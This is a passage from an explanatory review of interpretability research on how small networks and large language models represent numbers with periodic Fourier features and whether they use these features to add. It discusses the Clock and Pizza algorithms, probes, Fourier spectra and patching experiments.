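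*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both papers described individual neurons correctly, but neither showed how the neurons together produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the network gets from two matrices to their product. The coset account specifies when a neuron's inputs cancel but not how large they are otherwise, so a network could fit the account and still get many answers wrong. The account also omits the output biases.

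Their own account combines the two. The matrices of the most common four-dimensional representation shuffle five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, just as the rearrangements shuffle five objects. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors and is inactive when the combined rearrangement takes one to the other. A full circuit needs a neuron for each of the 25 pairs. This explains why networks in the earlier work rarely used another four-dimensional representation, which needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons.

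Wu and colleagues turned the coset account and their own into compact proofs for 100 networks trained on S₅. The coset proof gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Their own proof gave an average bound of 50.4% and took about a third as long as brute force. Their bound was near 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for the others. Many of the networks with a 0% bound did not fit their account, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks.

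A bound of 0% does not refute the coset account, since someone might find a better way to turn the account into a proof. A result about causal interventions, such as ablation and patching, is more worrying. The coset paper used these interventions to support its account, but when Wu and colleagues ran them on a network that the account could not fit, the results also seemed to support it. Most of the evidence about language models comes from interventions, because proofs are not feasible for them.

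### How much depends on the learning rule?

The networks in these studies all learned by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight should change. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested other learning rules by training networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. One was deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the output towards the correct answer and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity.

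When only the strongest frequencies in the input weights were kept, networks trained by backpropagation with Adam, a common optimiser, needed an average of 6.7 out of 15 possible frequencies to recover 95% of their full test accuracy. Networks trained by deep feedback control needed 9.3. They also spread the computation over more neurons, with an effective number of about 235 in the first hidden layer, compared with 154 for backpropagation.

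Sager and colleagues traced much of the difference in neurons to the size of the learning signal each neuron receives. Under backpropagation with Adam, weight decay shrinks the weights of neurons with weak signals towards zero. When the researchers gave every neuron in the first layer a signal of the same size, the effective number of neurons rose from 154 to 254, while test accuracy fell by about two percentage points. They found a similar effect in a language model with 30 million parameters, where balancing the decay cut the share of nearly unused MLP neurons from 24% to 1.3%. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on the optimiser, so it is unlikely to carry over to large language models.

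Some learning rules only memorised the training pairs. Every rule that generalised led to what Sager and colleagues regard as the same Fourier algorithm, and none led to the Pizza. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every case. Their evidence for a shared algorithm is weaker in the logits, where waves in a+b−c explained 57% of the variance under ordinary backpropagation, 42% with equal signals and 90% under deep feedback control. Nanda and colleagues' formula had explained 95% in their transformer. Under ordinary backpropagation and with equal signals, however, the fitted waves alone answered every unseen pair correctly.

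### Variants of one algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that researchers have mistaken differences between neurons for differences between algorithms. In their view, both transformers and networks without attention carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

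Under the exact theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to one class of numbers, and only one number belongs to both classes. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but a wave can pick out a rough equivalent of such a class. A wave with frequency 5 can peak near 0, 12, 24, 35 and 47 and also be high at their neighbours. McCracken and colleagues call these classes approximate cosets and report that neurons activate only on them. Combining several frequencies narrows the answer to a single number.

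If each frequency rules out a share of the remaining candidate answers, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues predict this for networks that have trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer, and their experiments confirm it. He and colleagues found all 11 possible frequencies in one network, but it had neither trainable embeddings nor a second hidden layer, so the prediction does not apply to it.

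*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesises that Clock and Pizza networks approximate the same map from a torus, the surface of a doughnut, to a circle, and differ only in the intermediate steps. Two numbers, each represented as a point on a circle, together define a point on the torus, and their sum is a point on a circle.

These proposals are compatible with Zhong and colleagues' measurements, because whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the algorithm includes. At the most abstract level, any two networks that always give the right answer agree, because they compute the same function. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is more specific, since it excludes a memorised table of sums, but it leaves out differences that affect experimental results. For example, if a researcher removes all but one circle, a Pizza network will fail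 on nearly opposite pairs and a Clock network will not. A more abstract description is more likely to hold for a language model, but it makes fewer predictions that could show it to be wrong.

Researchers have only recently tried to define when two explanations count as the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them compare two networks without first stating what either network does.

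Sun and Toneva test whether two networks are equivalent by making variants of each, altering only components that play no part in the task. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. Two networks get a high score, up to a maximum of 1, if the other network is at least as close to each one as its own variants are. They tested the method on 600 transformers that implement six known programs for deciding whether a list is a permutation. Networks with the same program scored high. Pairs of different programs that both rely on sorting averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting program averaged 0.01.

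Two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, were also compared on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The average score was 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia and 0.13 between the two families. Earlier circuit studies had likewise found one solution in the GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of all sizes. On this task, an explanation of the Pythia model with 160 million parameters should also hold for the one with 2.8 billion.

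Researchers must know which components belong to the circuit before they can run the test, so they still have to find the circuit by other means. The Pythia result is still the most direct support here for using a small model to explain a large one, but both models are language models from the same family. Sun and Toneva did not compare a language model with a network trained only on modular addition, or a Clock network with a Pizza network.

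## Do language models represent numbers with periodic features?

The small networks in the previous sections that learned a Fourier algorithm all began by placing numbers on circles. If language models handle numbers in a similar way, their representations of numbers should also contain waves. Fu and colleagues found waves in every language model they examined, but they also found them in a count of how often each number appears in text. Waves in a model may therefore only reflect its training data, and it is difficult to distinguish these from waves the model could compute with.

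### Finding the waves

Llama 3 has N = 1,000 number embeddings, e(0) to e(999), one for each of its number tokens. To measure how strongly they vary with period T, Fu and colleagues multiply each embedding by a wave of that period and add up the results:

C = Σ e(n) cos(2πn/T)

S = Σ e(n) sin(2πn/T)

power at period T = (‖C‖² + ‖S‖²) / N

Suppose one dimension of the embedding tends to be positive for numbers ending in 3 and negative for numbers ending in 8. With T = 10, the sine has the same signs for these numbers, so the products tend to be positive and add up. Without such a pattern, the products mostly cancel. Repeating the calculation for every period of the form 1000/k, where k is a whole number, gives the Fourier spectrum. Zhou and colleagues had used the same method in 2024 to study addition.

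The spectra have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the transformers GPT-2, Llama 3, Llama 4, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. The same peaks appear in language models with other architectures, such as Mamba and xLSTM. They also appear in GloVe and FastText, older methods that learn a fixed vector for each word and do not generate text.

Fu and colleagues then replaced each embedding with a single value, the frequency of that number in the training text, and the peaks were still there. This is probably because people prefer round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted 1.7 million numbers in a corpus of British English. The number 100 appeared 14,819 times, compared with 881 times for 99 and 429 times for 101. A Fourier transform breaks a list of counts with a sharp spike at every tenth entry into waves of periods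 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Rounding to tens can therefore produce all three main peaks.

### Why a peak is not enough

A feature of period 10 would be useful to a model if it revealed a number's last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10. Fu and colleagues test for this with a linear probe that predicts n mod T from e(n). Their theorem explains why such a probe can fail despite a large peak.

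Let μᵣ be the average embedding of the numbers with remainder r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. Let Φ_T be the total power at periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on down to T/(T−1), which are the waves that repeat every T numbers. Then

Φ_T = (N/T) Σᵣ ‖μᵣ − μ‖²

The power therefore measures how far apart the group averages are, but not how widely the members of each group are scattered. The theorem has two parts:

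- Power is necessary. If Φ_T = 0, all the group averages coincide, and no linear probe can predict n mod T better than chance.
- Power is not sufficient. For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

The claim of necessity is slightly too strong as stated, because its proof only covers probes that rely on differences between the averages. Suppose 0, 2 and 4 have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2. The even and odd numbers both have an average embedding of zero, so Φ₂ = 0, but the sign of the embedding still correctly predicts whether four of the six numbers are even or odd.

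To prove that power is not sufficient, Fu and colleagues construct an embedding with a single dimension. They write n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts how many times T fits into n, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm

For T = 10 and the numbers 0 to 99, r is the ones digit and m is the tens digit. With A = 1 and B = 0.01, the numbers ending in 7 lie between 7.00 and 7.09, those ending in 8 lie between 8.00 and 8.09, and a linear classifier can separate all ten groups. With A = 1 and B = 10, the embedding of each number is the number itself, so the numbers ending in 7 are at 7, 17, 27 and so on, with numbers ending in every other digit between them. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, one for each digit, so it classifies at most 19% of the numbers correctly. For the numbers 0 to 999, the limit is 10.9%, barely above chance. Yet for the numbers 0 to 99, Φ₁₀ is 825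 with either value of B, because changing B shifts all the group averages equally.

In this example, the amount of power at period 10 is misleading because the number line has some power at every period. Its spectrum passes smoothly through period 10, without a peak. But a visible peak can be just as misleading. The Fourier transform pools all 1,000 embeddings, so it can detect a wave far too weak to identify the last digit of any single number.

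### The same text with different architectures

To see when usable features develop, Fu and colleagues trained language models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The transformer reached 96% for remainders mod 2 and 85% for remainders mod 10. The mod 10 score corresponds to naming the last digit correctly about 87% of the time. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent architecture, reached 95% and 78%. An LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, stayed at chance for every modulus, although it had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

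The scatter within each group explains the difference. Fu and colleagues looked for the direction with the highest ratio of separation between groups to scatter within them. In the LSTM, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. The spectrum of the LSTM's embeddings also closely resembled that of the raw counts of how often each number appears, so the embeddings may hold little information about numbers beyond how common they are.

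Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections like a transformer's, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's score to 85% for mod 2 and 39% for mod 10. The transformer scored 85% for mod 10 when trained with Muon, a recent optimiser, and 72% with the more common AdamW. All these models had nearly the same peaks, so someone who looked only at the spectra would have missed these differences.

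### What the model learns from the text

In another set of experiments, Fu and colleagues kept the transformer and varied its training data. To limit the context available to the model, they cut the text into short windows or blocked attention so that only a few numbers could influence one another. In another condition, they replaced the original sequences of numbers with sequences from other documents, so the numbers still followed one another realistically but no longer matched the words around them. In the most drastic condition, they redrew every number at random, keeping only the overall frequencies.

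| Training data | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| No numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8% |
| Numbers redrawn at random | About 0% |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained in every condition. Number frequencies alone can produce them, but the model needs context to learn features that reveal the last digit. The surrounding words and other numbers each supply some of that context, since the score remains well above chance when either is missing.

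The model trained on the original text also learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster in later training than the model trained on randomly redrawn numbers. This is weak evidence that separable features help with arithmetic, because the second model had never seen numbers used sensibly and may have lacked much more than separable features.

### Arithmetic without text

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers of the same size only on addition problems, which removes the influence of ordinary text. With both optimisers, models trained on numbers of up to nine digits developed sharp peaks, and probes for mod 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. When every number and sum fitted in a single three-digit token, the peaks varied between runs and the probes stayed near chance. One of the AdamW runs still grokked, so a model can learn single-token addition without these features.

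The explanation lies in how the tokeniser divides long numbers. To compute 345,678 + 210,987, a model that uses three-digit tokens must add 678 and 987, which gives 1,665, then output 665 and carry 1. Each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry, so the task contains modular addition even though the full sum does not wrap around. If all the sums are below 1,000, no sum wraps around, so nothing in the task particularly favours features whose periods divide 1,000. A further test on six-digit addition supports this account. Three-digit tokens led to the usual peaks and probe scores, while six-digit tokens did not.

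These experiments change the tokens of the question and the answer together. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, varied them independently, using either one token per digit or one per number for each. They trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, and reversed the order of the digits so that a model could work out the ones digit first.

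What the models learned depended mostly on the format of the answer. Models that answered digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, whichever format the question used. At the "=" sign, a linear probe could read only the ones digit of their answer, and its accuracy on the other two digits stayed near chance. In models that had to output the whole number at once, all three digits were readable by the last layer. This suggests that the tokeniser affects the features mainly through what the model has to produce in one step. But Baeumel and colleagues probed the residual stream at "=" rather than the number embeddings, so they did not directly test where the Fourier peaks come from.

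The periods a model learns also depend on the number base. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases. The base-10 model had perfect probe scores for mod 2, 5 and 10, and the base-15 model for mod 3, 5 and 15. The base-16 model had peaks at arbitrary frequencies and probe scores at chance. They explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits arithmetic mod 10 into mod 2 and mod 5, and arithmetic mod 15 into mod 3 and mod 5, but cannot split arithmetic mod 16 because 16 is a power of a single prime. This would account for the results, but the evidence for it is thin because 16 was the only prime power tested. The results are much stronger evidence that periods 2, 5 and 10 are not built into the transformer architecture.

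### From 124 million to 671 billion parameters

Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on eight publicly available models. The table gives κ for five of them, as percentages. Where κ is negative, the probe did slightly worse than chance.

| Model | Parameters | Mod 2 | Mod 3 | Mod 5 | Mod 7 | Mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
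| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

The scores for mod 2, 5 and 10 are nearly perfect in every model. GPT-2 scores higher than the 300-million-parameter models from the controlled experiments despite being smaller, so size alone does not explain the result. Remainders unrelated to the decimal system are harder to decode, but some of the larger models represent them too. DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, scores 84.4% for mod 7 and 92.0% for mod 9, so its periodic features are not limited to decimal periods.

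Several waves together can identify a number exactly. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that describes each number from 0 to 999 by a set of sines and cosines. The probe recovered the values of numbers not seen in training almost perfectly from the embeddings of most Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, and did better than probes that assumed a straight line, a logarithmic scale or binary digits.

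OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern and the probe did poorly, but the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore does not require periodic embeddings. The model might still form the pattern in later layers, which Kadlčík and colleagues did not examine.

In other models, the waves do continue beyond the embeddings. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) placed numbers in sentences about time, medicine, cooking and arithmetic, and probed every layer of six models. Probes based on sine waves usually recovered the number with more than 90% accuracy, and a probe trained on one middle layer generally worked on the others. However, probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary sentences, so findings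 from studies that use only prompts such as "a+b=" may not apply to ordinary text.

### Waves or digits?

A model that represents numbers by their digits would also have a feature of period 10. Levy and Geva (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent numbers this way. Their argument starts from the models' mistakes in addition. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a typical wrong answer is 633 or 823, which has one wrong digit, rather than a near miss such as 834. When Llama added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

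Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit, with the ten possible values spaced evenly around a circle. They used 1,800 numbers for training and 200 for testing, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The average accuracy from the fourth layer on was 91% for Llama and 92% for Mistral. Probes that used bases other than 10 mostly stayed below 20%.

A single circle for the whole range up to 2,000 gave the right number less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. The result does not conflict with the accurate probes of Kadlčík and colleagues, which combine many waves.

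Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the digit circles. They gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and, in an early layer, moved the representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle. For the tens digit, this should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Changing the number along a single line instead of a circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. These results show that the circles have some causal role, but the low success rate means that Llama may also represent the same number in other ways, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

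These results do not settle whether the model stores digits or waves. For the ones digit, the two descriptions are identical. For the tens digit, a digit circle would place all the numbers from 370 to 379 at 252 degrees, while a wave of period 100 would spread them from 252 to 284.4 degrees. But a linear probe can rotate the whole circle back by 16.2 degrees, which puts every number within 18 degrees of the correct digit's point. The probe could then, in principle, read the tens digit perfectly from a smooth wave. The model's errors are also ambiguous, because a model with an accurate wave of period 10 and inaccurate longer waves would also make errors that are multiples of 10.

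Llama's hidden states during addition appear to combine several periods. Feucht and colleagues tested every period up to 150 and found clear waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 from about layer 15. The signal at longer periods was strong but less sharply tied to particular values. Separate circles for each digit would not by themselves explain the period of 20, because a number's position in that cycle depends on both its ones digit and whether its tens digit is even.

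### Why the periods differ from those of small networks

In the small networks, the periods depend on the modulus and on chance. For example, frequency 14 in Nanda and colleagues' network has a period of 113/14, or about 8.07. No frequency has an advantage when the modulus is prime. Multiplying every number by 14 modulo 113 keeps all correct sums correct but turns a wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency 14, so only the random starting weights can favour one over the other.

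Frequencies vary much less between language models. Štefánik and colleagues ranked the frequencies in the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama, Phi and OLMo families, and found that all eight had the same top 63. The periods matched despite different starting weights and architectures, presumably because the models share the decimal system and have similar tokenisers and training text.

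Text lacks the exact symmetry that favours waves in modular addition, but it can have a statistical one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that this is enough to produce waves. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P(i) and P(j) their separate probabilities. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec approximately learn the main eigenvectors of the table

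M(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Take the months as an example. If how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, each row of the table is a shifted copy of the row before. The eigenvectors of such a table are Fourier waves, for the same reason as with the shift tables of modular addition. Month number x then has pairs of coordinates of the form

√λₖ × (cos(2πkx/12), sin(2πkx/12))

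where λₖ depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls off with time. The slowest wave, with k = 1, is the strongest, so the months lie roughly on a circle.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Years, which do not repeat, form an open curve made of several waves. In the Wikipedia embeddings, this curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks down.

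Karkada and colleagues removed all information about how often months appear together from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supply the missing information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". The months and just ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle.

This theory explains how a model could learn circles without doing modular arithmetic, but it does not yet explain the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. If co-occurrence only fell steadily as the difference between two numbers grew, long waves would dominate and no short period would stand out. For a peak at period 10, numbers with the same last digit would also have to appear in similar contexts. The experiments with altered text suggest that context carries such information, but Karkada and colleagues tested their theory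 on months, years and US states, not on plain numbers.

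## Do language models use those periodic features to add?

A wave in a model's number embeddings may only reflect the model's training text. To show that the model uses the wave to add, a researcher has to change the wave and see whether the answers change. Zhou, Fu and colleagues ran the first such test in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers at most 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly.

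### Removing frequencies from GPT-2-XL

Let x be the vector that an attention or MLP sublayer adds to the residual stream, and let W be the part of the output matrix for the number tokens. Then Wx is the sublayer's direct contribution to the scores of the numbers from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of even numbers, and attention in layer 40 raises the scores of numbers with the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and 10. Throughout the last 15 layers, a Fourier transform of these contributions has sharp peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Unlike attention, the MLPs also contribute strong components with much longer periods.

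To remove a set of frequencies, Zhou and colleagues replaced x with the closest vector y whose contribution Wy contains none of them. They counted waves with periods below 10.4 as high-frequency, which includes all the waves that identify the last digit. The table shows the model's accuracy after they filtered every sublayer of a given kind.

| Filtered sublayers | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
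|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLPs mainly use low frequencies to approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly uses high frequencies to find remainders, such as whether the answer is even. The model's mistakes are consistent with this. Answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit when low frequencies were removed from the MLPs, and were off by less than 6 when high frequencies were removed from attention. The MLPs must hold remainders too, though, because removing their high frequencies barely reduces accuracy while attention still has its own, but reduces it by a further 51 percentage points once attention has lost them.

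The experiment shows that the model depends on periodic outputs, but not how it computes them, because the filter defines a frequency by its effect on the scores of the answers. Suppose a sublayer looked up the last digit in a table and promoted every number ending in 8. Its contribution would spike at every tenth number, and so would contain the same short waves as the counts of round numbers in text. Removing those waves would ruin the last digit, even though the sublayer never added angles.

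A model with GPT-2-XL's architecture, trained from scratch on the addition questions, reached 94.4% accuracy but showed no peaks at short periods. Its wrong answers were off by at most 2. The smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when Zhou and colleagues gave it frozen number embeddings from a pre-trained model. GPT-2-XL got its waves from pre-training on text, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that addition with single-token numbers only weakly favours waves.

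When larger models add incorrectly, their answers are usually off by a multiple of 10. With four worked examples in the prompt, this was true of 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's. The share was 87% for PaLM-2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals Zhou and colleagues could not examine. Only about a tenth of random errors would be multiples of 10. Either waves or separate digits could produce these errors, as with the errors that Levy and Geva studied.

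### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them. On a + b for all whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%.

Besides the waves, they found that one direction in GPT-J's activations grows almost linearly with the number, at least up to 99. They therefore described the activation for a number a as

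helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix fitted by linear regression. With a single period, this is a spring-shaped curve that climbs as it turns. With four, it has nine components, one of which is always zero because sin(πa) vanishes for whole numbers. The periods 2, 5 and 10 come from peaks in the spectrum, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

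They tested the helix by patching. They gave the model a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced its activation at that number with the fitted helix(a) for the right one. They then measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. As a baseline, they patched in the whole original activation. They also compared the helix with a polynomial and with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the nine directions in which the activations vary most. The table shows each method's result at its best layer in GPT-J.

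| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles without the line | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

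For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole activation and clearly beat PCA, even though PCA could pick any nine directions. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Deleting the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as deleting the entire activation.

This result is largely specific to addition and subtraction. For division by 5, the helix does no better than a polynomial, and for multiplication by 1.5 it is only slightly better. PCA beats it on both, so GPT-J's activations must contain something else that these tasks use. The result also covers a narrow range of numbers. The activation along one direction grows steadily up to 99 but jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

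### The case for the Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark then argue that the models add with the Clock algorithm. They worked out the steps in GPT-J, whose 28 layers run from 0 to 27:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into helix(a+b), with some help from attention.
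4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few more heads turn helix(a+b) into scores for the answers.

The evidence for the copying comes from patching individual attention heads. In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 heads account for 84% of the effect of attention at the last token. Of these 20, 11 mainly carry the helices of a and b, five write helix(a+b) towards the output, and four do both.

MLPs affect the final scores more than attention does, with a total direct effect of 8.20 compared with 1.20. From layer 14 to layer 18, helix(a+b) fits the MLP outputs increasingly well, and most of the MLPs' influence passes through later layers. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and the MLPs act more directly on the answer. At some layers, the nine components of helix(a+b) describe the state at the last token better than 27 PCA directions do.

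The analysis goes down to single neurons. Keeping 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and fixing the rest at their average activity still let GPT-J complete 80% of the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of these neurons as

N(a, b) = Σₜ cₜ t + Σₜ Σ_T cₜ,T cos(2π(t − dₜ,T)/T)

where t takes the values a, b and a+b, T runs over the four periods, and c and d are fitted constants. When they put these formulas in place of the neurons' real inputs, the model kept roughly 75% of its accuracy. Neurons in the earlier MLPs depend more on the terms in a and b, and those in the later ones depend more on a+b.

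Models may also use circles rather than a line because circles tolerate small errors better. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by their positions on it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. A small error on the line is enough to land on the neighbouring number, whereas a circle of period 10 keeps neighbours well apart.

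The circles also help to explain GPT-J's mistakes. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. This is probably because period 10 dominates the final scores, so a number 10 away from the correct answer also scores highly. Forgotten carries are a less likely cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more likely to come from sums that needed a carry.

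### What a good fit leaves open

These experiments provide much more evidence about how GPT-J represents numbers than about how it adds them. Any model that adds correctly must have a representation at the last token that depends on a+b before it can answer. The good fit of helix(a+b) shows that in GPT-J this representation consists largely of a few periodic components and a linear one. It does not show how the model computes helix(a+b) from helix(a) and helix(b), which is the step that defines the Clock algorithm.

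Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small Clock networks, but they could not isolate the computation. They fitted the neurons' inputs, but the neurons' effects on the answer scores, though periodic, were too complex for simple trigonometric formulas.

The Pizza algorithm is one alternative to the Clock, since it also starts and ends with circles. If the heads that copy the two helices write them into the same directions, the residual stream adds them, which gives twice the midpoint that the Pizza algorithm needs. Errors could help distinguish the two algorithms, because Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on a circle. For example, 1 and 6 are opposite with periods 10 and 2. Period 5 still works for them but cannot distinguish 7 from 2 or 12, so a Pizza mechanism with these periods should often be off by 5. When GPT-J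 is wrong, it is usually off by 10, which is some evidence against a pure Pizza mechanism. It doesn't prove that GPT-J uses a Clock, because a table of digit sums could also produce the right waves in a+b.

The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix describes its input numbers well, but helix(a+b) describes its state at the last token considerably less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that its gated MLPs bias it toward other methods, and they think it likely that language models combine several algorithms. In a blog post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni is nevertheless hopeful, because of the similarity to a one-layer transformer, that an understanding of small models can scale to larger ones. The results justify some of that hope for how models represent numbers, but for the addition algorithm they mostly show that the Clock is a reasonable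 hypothesis.

### Newer models and longer numbers

All three models have at most 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of DeepSeek-V3, and had to produce each answer as one token in a single forward pass through their layers. People rarely need a model for such sums, and commercial models often use a tool for larger calculations (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026, *Close enough?*). Even for short sums, it is uncertain whether other models use the same mechanism. Feucht and colleagues, who found Fourier addition in Llama-3.1-8B, do not assume that it generalises beyond that model.

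There is now direct evidence that models differ in how much of their answer depends on Fourier-like directions alone. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used an optimiser to find a small set of directions in which swapping two activations also swaps the model's answers, then ranked the directions by how closely they match Fourier features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 most Fourier-like of the 16 directions recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B, the 11 most Fourier-like of the 22 directions recovered only 23%, and the other 11 recovered 7%. Most of the effect in Gemma appeared only when both halves were swapped together.

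When Juan and colleagues changed the Fourier features directly, Llama gave the intended answer 52% of the time. Gemma did so about 5% of the time, close to chance, even though its late layers contain a visible circle of period 10. They call the Fourier geometry a signature and not a causal basis. The models differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. One possible reason is that Llama writes a two-digit answer as one token, while Gemma has to store the second digit while it writes the first. Some of Gemma's directions seem to store that digit, because changing them left the first digit unchanged and redirected the second in 77.6% of cases.

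Longer numbers bring in carrying, which has no counterpart in addition modulo a prime. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers. This model writes one digit at a time, starting from the left, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it has not yet written. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

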